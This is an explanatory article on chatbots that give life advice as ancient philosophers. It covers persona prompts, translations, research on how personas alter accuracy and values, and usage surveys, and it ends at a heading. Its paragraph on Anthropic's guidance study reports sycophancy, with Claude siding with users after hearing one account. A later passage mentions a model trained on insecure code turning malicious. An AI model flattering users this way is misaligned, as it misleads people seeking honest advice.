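# Chatbots that give everyday advice in the voice of ancient philosophers, and how they mislead users about its source

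## What are philosopher chatbots, and who is really giving the advice?

A philosopher chatbot is a chatbot set up, or simply asked, to answer as a named philosopher of the past. Common choices are Seneca, Socrates, Confucius and Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor whose private notes survive as the *Meditations*. Users bring these chatbots everyday problems, such as a bad job, a divorce or an ageing parent, and get advice in the first person, as if the philosopher were speaking. A language model writes the replies. Developers train this kind of program on large amounts of text to continue a text one small piece at a time, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant.

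Suppose a woman has quarrelled with a colleague over who deserves credit for a project. She describes the quarrel to a "Marcus Aurelius" chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot replies with a calm paragraph that includes a memory of difficult men at court, a line that sounds like the *Meditations*, and the suggestion that she talk to the colleague privately before going to her manager. Six parties contributed to that paragraph: Marcus, his translators, the later writers who described him, the company that trained the model, the operator who told the model to be Marcus, and the woman.

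The woman is invented, but the setting is real. Stoic Simple, a website about Stoicism, listed fifty topics for an AI "Marcus Aurelius", including job stress, workplace bullying and fights with family. In one conversation in the site's *Marcus Aurelius Stoicism Advice*, the questioner addresses the AI as "Emperor Marcus Aurelius" and thanks him for his time before asking about elderly parents.

The makers also published their persona prompt, the written instructions for the character the model plays. The makers ask the model to "pretend that you are Roman Emperor Marcus Aurelius", alone in his quarters at Sirmium in early AD 180 and unaware that he will die in a few months. He should calmly accept that his visitor lives far in the future. He should draw on the *Meditations*, historical records and the teachings of Epictetus, and mention his own experiences or passages he wrote. He should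 avoid "thou art" and numbered lists.

The prompt contains no passage from the *Meditations*, so any quotation or memory the model offers has to come from its training. Yet Stoic Simple tells readers that the persona "literally thinks that it's Marcus Aurelius" and that the responses are "entirely its own". These claims are hard to reconcile with the prompt, whose first sentence is a request to pretend.

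### Who contributes what

Provenance means where each part of an answer came from, whether the author's text, later writing about the author, the model's general training or the operator's instructions. In the quarrel example, it is hard to tell which part came from which source.

Marcus supplied some themes and perhaps a sentence. He wrote in Greek, so translators chose the English wording and created much of the tone that readers now hear as his. Other philosophers contributed even less. Socrates wrote nothing, so a model playing him depends on Plato, Xenophon and later writing about them. DeepAI's chatbot *Zeno of Citium* introduces itself as the founder of Stoicism, but Zeno's books survive only in fragments and reports by others.

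A chatbot's wording sometimes reveals the influence of later writers. The chatbot in Linguaporta's *Timeless Dialogue with Socrates* opens with "Greetings, seeker of wisdom! I am Socrates, a philosopher from ancient Greece," and adds that he is known for his method of questioning. The greeting reads like an encyclopedia entry rewritten in the first person. It is also a small anachronism, because no Greek of the fifth century BC thought of his country as ancient.

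The company that trained the model can also shape the advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's chatbot, was sycophantic (too ready to agree or praise) in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. A common form of this was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic trained newer models on artificial relationship scenarios based on such cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance.

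Anthropic does not claim to know how much of that drop came from the new training data, and the study is about Claude in general, not about Claude playing a Stoic. Still, when an operator writes a persona prompt, a company has already taught the model when to push back, and one paragraph about Sirmium would probably not undo all of that training. The user also shapes the advice, because the woman told only her side of the quarrel and "Marcus" has nothing else to go on.

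Users usually can't trace a sentence in the reply back to its origin from the reply alone. The philosophy blog News For Wombats, in *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), discusses the historian Jordan Sand's argument that language models and primary sources go badly together. The models' output reflects the text they trained on, but they "aren't built to stress over verbatim originals". The blogger acknowledges that someone may find a way around the problem.

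Humanitext Antiqua partly avoids this problem. A Japanese team reorganised a database of Greek and Latin texts so that users can always check the sources behind a generated answer (Nagoya University, 2024). The system retrieves passages from the database and gives them to the model before it answers. Users can verify those passages, but the model still supplies the step from an ancient passage to advice such as "talk to your colleague first".

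### What the makers offer

The simplest products feature one philosopher at a time. The Japanese service Linguaporta has a Socrates chatbot and *Timeless Dialogue with Marcus Aurelius*, which begins with "Salve, my friend!" The Marcus Aurelius chat has a small-print warning underneath about "speculation or creative elements".

Other makers offer a range of thinkers. Talk to Stoa, or Stoa for short, lists eleven "minds", from Marcus Aurelius and Epictetus to Confucius, Sun Tzu and Lucretius. Its maker promises far more than most about where its answers come from. It says each thinker's answers are "drawn only from their own writings" and from the testimony of people who knew them, and it promises "No invented quotes" and a published bibliography. After one free question, users buy credits or pay 29.95 euros for a downloadable persona, which includes the thinker's full works and a "voice profile".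 The maker recommends the persona to anyone "who would rather ask a Stoic than a generic chatbot", but it runs inside a generic chatbot, the buyer's own ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

CarlosEdu posted a rival catalogue of eight philosophers as *Symposia AI*. Its description has less about sources and more about the customer. The slogan is "Wisdom that talks back", and the service offers the philosophers' thought "applied to your actual life, decisions, and struggles". Users who cannot choose a philosopher can let the service choose for them.

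General chatbots such as ChatGPT can also answer as an ancient philosopher if a user asks them to. Some people save the instructions as a custom version for others to use. For example, the directory There's An AI For That lists *Marcus Aurelius the Advisor*, which has ready-made opening questions like "How do I handle stress?"

APPA, an association of philosophers who counsel clients, makes the most modest promise. It offers bots "designed to simulate the minds of great philosophers", but says one purpose of the bots is to remind users that human counsellors are "far superior" in empathy, insight and understanding. APPA certifies such counsellors, so it has an interest in saying so.

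### From Ask Delphi to an AI Socrates

Ask Delphi, a research system that generated moral judgements under an ancient name, came before any of these products. The Allen Institute for AI, a laboratory in Seattle, put it online on 14 October 2021, as The Verge reported in *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). Visitors typed in a situation and got a short judgement. The researchers named the system after the oracle that the ancient Greeks consulted, according to The Japan Times (2021).

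*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi worked. The researchers compiled 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations and trained a language model to predict them. Delphi labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations held back from training, it matched the crowd's judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general model of the period. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries.

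That 92.8% measures agreement with the people who supplied the judgements. In a later version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang and colleagues describe those people as primarily "educated, white crowdworkers in the US". So visitors to Delphi, which is named after a Greek oracle, were getting a prediction of contemporary American opinion.

Delphi's predictions were also unreliable at times. The Japan Times reported that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked it whether to kill one person to save others. Its answer was no for saving one, yes for saving 100, and no for saving 101. Not all of its judgements were about morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a scholarly reply to the project, cites the verdict "It's bad" on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is surely medical advice.

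Delphi's makers cautioned, in a statement quoted by the science magazine Nautilus, that they did not intend the system to give people moral advice. Critics doubted the disclaimer would help. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, ordinary users might credit the "hyperbolically named moral oracle" with moral authority. In a report preserved by the AI Incident Database, a commentator named Karlan expected people to treat "Delphi says X" as morally authoritative whatever the disclaimers. Neither critic tested these predictions. Delphi had an ancient name, but unlike today's philosopher chatbots, it did not try to sound ancient in its answers ("It's rude").

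Chatbots began speaking as ancient philosophers once general chatbots could take on a character from a paragraph of instructions. By June 2023 the directory Beyond the AI listed *Marcus Aurelius AI* (2023), a mentor called Marcus on the messaging app Telegram, with daily lessons, quizzes and paid plans from $2 a month. In May 2024 Nagoya University announced its Humanitext system, telling readers in the headline that they could consult Socrates about their lives.

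In the summer of 2025, visitors to an exhibition called BAR AI Socrates talked to an AI Socrates about work, careers and relationships. According to Humanitext's *BAR AI Socrate Event Report Released* (2025), about 96% of the 314 survey respondents were satisfied or very satisfied. They had chosen both to visit and to fill in the survey, so the figure is mostly evidence that they enjoyed themselves. The idea was still current in September 2026, when the university published *Life advice from Socrates at a bar in Tokyo?* (2026).

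### How many people ask

Figures on personal advice exist for chatbots in general, and they vary considerably with the question asked. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 42% who use them to search for information (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they use them for emotional support or advice.

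Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with 27% of US adults who use the internet having significant emotional or social interactions with AI. These include confiding and romantic roleplay as well as advice on important life issues, which probably explains much of the gap.

A poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that 21% use chatbots for personal guidance, including 42% of Generation Z. Among all who use chatbots this way, 54% found the chatbot more helpful than family and friends, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026). An earlier poll, in Ipsos' *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, put overall use at 18%. The rise from 18% to 21% is weak evidence of growth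 because the polls had different pollsters and wording.

Some users act on a chatbot's advice. The Korean journalist Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, reports a survey of 1,110 young jobseekers in South Korea in which 70% had confided a worry to a generative AI, and 76% of those had put its advice into practice.

Company records give smaller percentages because they count conversations rather than people. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, which it defined as asking what one should do in one's own life. Health made up 27% of these and careers 26%, so the quarrel at work is fairly typical. In an OpenAI study, which Tech.co covered in *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, only 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships, feelings and personal reflection.

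Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people use philosopher chatbots. The surveys above did not ask whether the chatbot was playing a character. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, sorts messages by broad topic, so a question to "Seneca" about money could not be told apart from other messages on the same topic. Sales figures for the specialist products would also be incomplete, because anyone can ask a general chatbot to play Seneca for free.

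### Three mistakes about the source

The woman with the quarrel could be wrong about her advice in three separate ways.

She could think a person wrote the reply. This seems unlikely on a site that advertises an AI Marcus Aurelius, and some visitors to the Socrates bar said they talked more freely because they knew it was an AI. The risk is greater once somebody copies the reply into a post or message without its label.

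She could know a machine wrote the reply and still think Marcus said what is in it. Stoic Simple's prompt encourages this belief because it directs the model to cite passages and experiences without supplying any. The line in her reply might be a real sentence from some translation, a loose paraphrase, or something Marcus never wrote. Stoa addresses this worry by promising "No invented quotes." A notice that the speaker is an AI would not show her where the words came from.

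Or she could accept that a machine wrote every word and still assume that Marcus's philosophy supports the advice. This is the hardest error to catch, because checking it takes some knowledge of Stoicism. Checking the quotations is not enough, since a reply could be good Stoic advice without containing one authentic sentence. A chatbot could also misapply a real passage. Marcus opens the second book of the *Meditations* by telling himself that he will meet meddling and ungrateful people that day, that they cannot harm him, and that he and they exist to work together. A chatbot could quote this accurately to an employee whose supervisor bullies her, and conclude that she should put up with it. But Marcus was writing to himself, as an emperor with no supervisor, and an accurate quotation does not show that he would have told her the same.

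## How does a language model produce an ancient author's voice?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, then draws one and adds it to the text. It repeats this until the answer ends.

In a philosopher chatbot, the text so far begins with something the user usually never sees. The operator's persona prompt comes first, then the user's question, then whatever the model has already written of its answer. Call the persona prompt $c$, the question $x$ and the answer $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$. The probability of the whole answer is then

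$$P(y \mid c, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c, x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

That is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The persona prompt $c$ appears in every factor, so "You are Seneca" affects the choice of every token.

A small change in the probability of each token can greatly change the probability of the whole answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persona prompt doubles the probability of each token in a 50-token answer in Seneca's manner. The whole answer becomes $2^{50}$ times as probable, or about a quadrillion times.

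Three words in the prompt can shift the probabilities because the model learned during training which kinds of text tend to follow which. Text that follows Seneca's name often includes letters to a friend and remarks about wasted time, but few bullet points. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the result as role-play. The most plausible continuation is the sort of text we would expect from someone who fits the description in the prompt.

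The role-play is improvised, though. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't choose one, but gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object, and it may name a different one if the player regenerates that reply. The memory of difficult men at court that "Marcus" offered the woman with the quarrel would arise in the same way. If she regenerated the reply, she might get a different memory or different advice.

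Operators can reduce this variation with a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low temperature $T$, the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at a higher temperature it picks other tokens more often. A low temperature makes "Marcus" more consistent but not more accurate.

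Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that post-training then refines one of them, a helpful character they call the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a philosopher chatbot involves two characters, the Assistant that the company trained and the philosopher that the operator asked for. That would explain why a chatbot playing Marcus Aurelius is encouraging and ends with a practical next step, even though the *Meditations* is rarely like that.

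### Whose English is it?

A model that answers in English learned how Marcus Aurelius sounds in English largely from translators and from people quoting them. In free online texts, the translator is often George Long, a Victorian scholar. The Online Books Page, a catalogue of free books, lists his translations of the *Meditations* (1862) and the *Discourses of Epictetus* (1877) as his best-known works, so a model may have learned both Stoics' English wording partly from him.

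Long's translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* is widely available. Standard Ebooks, which produces free e-books, uses it for its edition, working from a transcription by the Internet Classics Archive, a free online library. According to *Best Translation of Meditations by Marcus Aurelius*, a blog post from Orion Philosophy, the translation is also on Project Gutenberg and in many cheap print editions, and there is "a reasonable chance" that a line quoted online is Long's. We can only guess how much of a given model's imitation of Marcus comes from Long, but the share is probably not near zero.

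Victorian readers already disagreed about how Marcus should sound. In 1897, The Spectator's *Current Literature* recalled that the poet and critic Matthew Arnold had praised Long's precision but complained mildly that he lacked style and rhythm. A year later, The Spectator found the missing "spirit and vigour" in a new translation by Gerald Rendall.

Translations of the *Meditations* can differ widely in tone, as a sentence from the sixth book shows. In Rendall's translation, Marcus recommends a life of truth and justice "with charity even to the false and the unjust". Long's has "with a benevolent disposition even to liars and unjust men". "Charity" and "benevolent disposition" both translate the Greek adjective *eumenēs*, which means something like "kindly", but Rendall's wording sounds religious and Long's sounds like a formal assessment of someone's character.

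Long also has Marcus address himself as "thou". The Greek word was the ordinary singular "you", whereas "thou" was already old-fashioned in 1862, so Long added some of the antiquity that English readers hear. Stoic Simple's makers told their model to avoid "thou art", presumably because it tends to use such phrases, and *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models put misplaced thees and thous into nineteenth-century dialogue. Generations of English readers likewise met Plato's Socrates through one Victorian translator, Benjamin Jowett, and Confucius through another, James Legge.

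Models also train on writing about Marcus by people who had their own purposes. According to Heather Ellis, a liberal Anglican scholar of the 1860s called him "the holiest of the heathen", while a more conservative Christian writer saw him as a "gloomy and fanatical persecutor" of the early Church. Modern material about him includes self-help books, quotation sites and his portrayal in the film *Gladiator*.

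Descriptions like these can shape a character even without examples of how the character talks. Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no demonstrations of this, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. A thousand blog posts describing Marcus as serene and practical could likewise teach a model to portray him that way, whether or not the *Meditations* supports that description.

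### Four ways to build the chatbot

The makers of a philosopher chatbot have four basic methods, which they can combine.

| Method | What it adds | Is the author's text in front of the model when it answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt alone | A name, a setting and some manners | No |
| Persona prompt with sample passages | Sentences to imitate | Only the passages the operator pasted in |
| Retrieval | Passages chosen to suit the question | Yes, whatever the search returns |
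| Fine-tuning | A voice that lasts without a long prompt | No, unless the operator adds retrieval or sample passages |

A persona prompt takes a few minutes to write and may be all the operator needs for a short exchange. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of telling a model to answer elegantly as a British nobleman. Such prompts produce a superficial likeness, but the character is prone to slip over many turns or when the scene changes.

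Sample passages work because a model can continue a pattern from a few examples. If an operator pastes in three paragraphs of Long, the model's next paragraph will probably sound like Long. The passages stay the same whatever the user asks, so they help more with style than with doctrine.

A retrieval system such as Humanitext compares the question with stored passages and adds the closest matches, $d$, to the prompt, so the model now computes $P(y \mid c, d, x)$. Wang and colleagues describe a similar system for novels that retrieves relevant parts of a character's history. Models predicted the character's decisions more consistently when the prompt included those parts.

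Retrieval can still fail in two ways. The search can return a poor match, which is a real risk when a user asks about a line manager and the passages were written by an emperor. The passages also only shift the probabilities, as the persona prompt does, so the model may stretch a passage's meaning or ignore it. Stoa's downloadable persona is harder to classify, because how the buyer's own chatbot handles the file determines whether the model receives the relevant page.

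Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller set of texts, which adjusts the numbers that produce its probabilities. How faithful the result is to the author depends on which texts the developer picks. The Dennett model was fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's own writings. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) took a very different approach to building a Socrates in *Character-LLM*.

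The team started with a profile of each character, usually the Wikipedia page. They gave sections of it to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and asked for scenes that were likely to have happened. GPT-3.5 then expanded each scene into a script, including the character's private thoughts. For Socrates, this produced about 1,600 scenes and nearly 900,000 words, which the team used to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a small open model. Plato's dialogues influenced this training text only through Wikipedia and what GPT-3.5 had already learned of them.

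The team also wrote "protective" scenes in which the character is baffled by repeated questions about things he could not know, such as how to program in Python. After training on a small number of these scenes, the models portrayed the character as ignorant on new questions too. This removes the most obvious anachronisms, but it could also make the source harder to judge, because a Socrates who has never heard of Python seems more authentic even though no more of his words come from a Greek text.

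### The same advice in two registers

A user might ask any of these chatbots, "A colleague takes credit for my work; should I confront her?" Both answers below are invented examples, not chatbot output. Each column reads from top to bottom.

| Plain answer | The same answer in Marcus's register | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, but talk to her in private first. | Go to her, but go alone, before you carry the matter to others. | Wording |
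| Stay calm and stick to one incident. | Speak without anger, and name a single deed. | Wording |
| She may not realise she did it. | No one errs willingly; perhaps she does not see her fault. | Wording and the reason |
| Keep a record of what you contribute. | Keep an account of your labours, as I keep my notebooks beside the Danube. | Wording, plus a memory |
| If it happens again, tell your manager. | If she persists, lay the matter before the one set over you both. | Wording |

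Nearly all the wording changed, but the recommendation didn't. Both answers tell the user to take the same steps in the same order.

The third row does add some philosophy. The plain answer is a guess about one colleague, while the answer in Marcus's voice applies his doctrine that people do wrong out of ignorance. The doctrine covers even a colleague who knew what she was doing, since a Stoic would say she was mistaken about what is worth having. The fourth row adds only decoration. Marcus did write notes on campaign near the Danube, but they were not a log of his work, so mentioning them makes the advice seem to have a precedent that it lacks.

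A model could also have taken the persona further. Marcus argues in the fourth book of the *Meditations* that praise makes a thing neither better nor worse. An answer based on that argument might be that the user has lost nothing of value and can let the matter go. The same persona prompt could lead to either answer, but the assistant usually gives reassurance and practical tips, which probably makes the first answer more likely.

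### Does a persona change the substance?

Early research on this question tested factual answers because they are easy to mark. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. The roles were mostly occupations and relationships, such as lawyer or mother, rather than named individuals. The team assigned each role in a short prompt ("You are a lawyer") and compared the model's answers with those it gave without a role.

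No role significantly improved accuracy across four families of open models, and some roles lowered it. Picking the best role for each question after the fact would have raised scores considerably, but the methods tested for picking it in advance often did no better than choosing at random. The models are now old, even the ones from 2024 in the paper's later version.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer drop in accuracy. On a standard knowledge test, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when prompted to be a mathematics expert.

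The same personas improved writing, role-play and the extraction of information from a text. The researchers suggest that a persona strengthens what post-training taught, such as tone and format, but interferes with the recall of facts from earlier training. But two models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning improved overall with almost any persona. All six models in the study were open models well behind today's best, so the size of the loss may differ in newer, stronger models. Still, a persona could make a philosopher chatbot sound more like Marcus without making its facts about Marcus any more reliable.

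Advice depends on values as well as facts, and a persona affects the values a model expresses more than the facts it states. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which a model's moral decisions shifted with the political ideology or cultural background of its assigned persona. Most of those studies varied only one trait at a time.

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, November 2025) measured such shifts in 15 models as they played 100 different personas. For each persona, the models answered a 30-question moral psychology questionnaire ten times. They answered each question with a rating from 0 to 5, for instance of how far they agreed with a moral statement.

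For each question, they calculated how widely a model's average rating varied across personas (the standard deviation), then averaged the result over all 30 questions. This average ranged from 0.66 points for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some individual personas had much larger effects. One raised the models' average score for respect for authority from 2.55 without a persona to 4.58, but barely changed their score for concern about harm, which was 4.20 with the persona and 4.11 without. So a persona can greatly change some of a model's stated values while having little effect on others.

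The team also measured how much a model's ratings varied when it answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by about 0.01 points on average and DeepSeek V3 by about 0.3. Differences between the companies that made the models accounted for nearly all of the variation in consistency, and model size had no systematic effect. The researchers infer that post-training determines how steadily a model holds a character's views, which is plausible, but they compared finished models rather than varying the training. None of this involved ancient philosophers, and giving ratings on a questionnaire is quite different from giving advice about a colleague.

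In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer difficult moral dilemmas under five sets of instructions, based on Bentham, Kant, Aristotle and two recent philosophers, Nel Noddings and T. M. Scanlon. Each dilemma came in two versions that swapped what would happen if nobody acted. For example, the model had to decide in one version whether to have a friend put down an injured deer, and in the other whether to stop the friend from doing so. A persona with a settled view should therefore answer yes to one version and no to the other.

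In about a third of the dilemmas (218 of 657), at least one persona consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. The rest include dilemmas where a persona's preference changed with the wording, so not all of them are cases of agreement.

However, these instructions did much more than name a philosopher. The Aristotelian persona had to ask what a person of complete virtue would do, and could not use overall happiness or universal rules as its main reasons. The researchers also chose dilemmas without an obvious answer and required a yes or no. "You are Seneca" leaves the model to supply the doctrine itself, and most everyday questions allow a safe middle course, such as talking to a colleague privately. I expect a bare name to change fewer recommendations than the doctrinal prompts did, but that comparison has not been made.

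Fine-tuning a model's style can also change its factual claims. Marks and colleagues discuss a result from late 2025 in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. In their explanation, training on an answer makes the model more like a character who would give that answer, and someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

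This could matter for anyone who fine-tunes a Marcus chatbot on Long's translation, because the Victorian vocabulary might push the model towards a Victorian gentleman's assumptions as well as an emperor's philosophy. Marks and colleagues also describe a possible remedy. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it became malicious in unrelated conversations, but this did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. A developer could similarly pair each training passage with a prompt that asks for Long's English, so that the old-fashioned wording would be weaker evidence of who is supposed to be speaking.

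## Do the answers say what the ancient authors said?

A chatbot's answer can match what an ancient author said only if something by or about that author survives. The surviving texts for the philosophers people most like to consult are often second-hand, and few were written as advice to strangers.

### What the philosophers left behind

Socrates is the extreme case because he wrote nothing, and our two main sources, Plato and Xenophon, describe rather different men. In the dialogues that scholars usually date earliest, Plato's Socrates questions people until their definitions fail, and he often leaves them without an answer. Xenophon's Socrates gives practical advice more readily. In the *Memorabilia*, he urges Chaerecrates, who has fallen out with his older brother, to make the first friendly move. So a "Socrates" who tells the woman with the quarrel to go and talk to her colleague has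 some ancient support, but from Xenophon rather than Plato.

Stoa's maker promises that its thinkers speak "in their own register, inside their own lifetime". For Socrates, the maker has to choose one ancient writer's version of how he spoke or blend several, and a blend is a character that no ancient writer described.

Epictetus published nothing either. His student Arrian took notes in his classroom at Nicopolis, in western Greece, and later condensed them into a short handbook, the *Enchiridion*. *Rediscovering Practice and Inquiry in Academic Education* (2022) quotes a lesson in which Epictetus mocks teachers who invite people to hear them read their commentaries. He was often rude to the young men who came to study philosophy with him, whereas few chatbots are rude to their users.

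Followers of Confucius compiled the *Analects*, probably over several generations. Most of it is very short exchanges, and some of the answers depend on who is asking. In the eleventh book, two students ask whether they should act at once on what they have learned. Confucius tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first, and tells Ran Qiu to go ahead. When a third student asks why, he explains that Ran Qiu holds back while Zilu has enough energy for two. A chatbot given one paragraph about a user is unlikely to be able to tailor its advice this way, however accurately it can reproduce the *Analects*.

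Marcus, as noted earlier, wrote to himself. Seneca is the main exception because his 124 surviving letters to Lucilius give advice to a friend, and he probably wrote them with other readers in mind. A Seneca chatbot therefore has an ancient precedent for giving personal advice. A Marcus or Socrates who welcomes a stranger and helps with a problem at work is partly invented, and would be even if a classicist wrote every reply.

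A maker could restrict a chatbot to the historical record. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes how the National Gallery of Denmark tried this with a chatbot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. The museum used retrieval to limit the chatbot to a curated collection of sources, and was confident that it could not say anything untrue. But the chatbot could not answer most of the questions visitors might ask, including what the artist loved or hated. A Danish critic complained of "polite and profoundly bland answers". Carl-Nielsen died in 1945 and left far more evidence about her life than Socrates did. A Socrates chatbot with the same restriction could not give any advice about job interviews, which is a problem for a product that sells advice.

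### Can a model write from inside another period?

Even when an author's views are well documented, a model's answer may reflect the assumptions of people who lived long after the author, because they wrote nearly all of its training text.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this on English books from 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a paragraph from one of these books, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style for at least 200 words. The prompt contained either one or twenty examples of period prose. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914.

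One paragraph from 1913 described film projection and then the use of "cold light" in photography. In GPT-4o's continuation, cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images under varying light conditions". GPT-1914's continuation was about gelatine plates and paper coated with collodion. It made less sense but sounded much more like writing from 1913.

To measure this across many passages, the team trained another model to estimate when a text was published. Its estimates for the real passages formed one distribution, and its estimates for each model's continuations formed another. The team then compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

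$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of real passages that the dating model assigns to period $i$, $Q_i$ is the share of imitations it assigns to that period, and $M_i$ is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if they don't overlap.

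In a hypothetical case where the dating model places 90% of real passages before 1950, the divergence is about 0.30 if it places only 30% of the imitations before 1950, and about 0.004 if it places 85% of them there. The actual results follow.

| Continuations compared with real prose of 1905–1914 | Divergence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example in the prompt | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, twenty examples in the prompt | 0.350 |
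| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages | 0.002 |

GPT-4o still wrote in a twenty-first-century style when prompted with period prose, and nineteen extra examples didn't help. Fine-tuning a smaller version of the model worked about as well as training a model only on old books.

But the dating model probably relied on fairly crude clues, so a text could pass while containing modern ideas. The researchers therefore picked 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. In one, Alsace is part of Germany. Another covers beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. For each passage, the team wrote a question it could answer, then put the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and versions of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on the other passages.

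Three experts judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of answers from GPT-4o mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned models. They found the task hard and often had to look things up. They agreed 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. One judgement call was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" They didn't rate the real passages, so it's unclear how far 80% falls short of the score for genuine prose.

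A further test with new experts gave a clearer result. Each expert saw four unlabelled answers, one from each of three models and one from a real book, and had to pick the real one. They picked correctly 56% of the time (83 of 149), compared with 25% for guessing. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o mini's 4%.

The period the researchers studied seriously limits how far their results apply to philosopher chatbots. Antiquity could be harder for a model because it is more remote and left much less text. It could also be easier in one respect, because Marcus Aurelius is all over the internet, while the researchers used ordinary books. A model writing in English also has no authentic ancient style to match, only the styles of translators.

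The models are also old, and newer ones do much better. *Chronologic*, the 2026 follow-up by Underwood and colleagues, has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. On the tasks that require writing a passage or a line of dialogue, GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-5.6 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, on a scale where real passages average 90. When GPT-6 Astra aimed for a particular year, a model that estimates when a text was written typically dated its output to within about four years of the target. So the 2025 finding that models still write in a present-day style when prompted to imitate the past no longer holds for the best models.

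The earlier paper's tentative suggestion that simulating the past reliably might require training on period text alone now also looks doubtful, at least for chatbots. Talkie-1930, a model trained only on text from before 1931, scored 32.9 on the same writing tasks.

The newest models still caricature the past by exaggerating how it differs from the present, for instance by making female characters in nineteenth-century fiction unusually pious. A model that did the same to Marcus would probably make him always serene, but he opens the fifth book of the *Meditations* by persuading himself to get out of bed. *Chronologic* can't show whether models make that mistake, because its makers avoided well-known authors who are often quoted online, as Marcus is.

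Training a chatbot only on ancient texts isn't a realistic solution. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, needed 54 billion tokens of historical text for their model, and all surviving ancient Greek and Latin literature is a tiny fraction of that. The closest option for Confucius may be the classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which uses no text later than 1840. But such a model would learn about Confucius from more than two thousand years of commentary as well as from the *Analects*.

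### Staying in character

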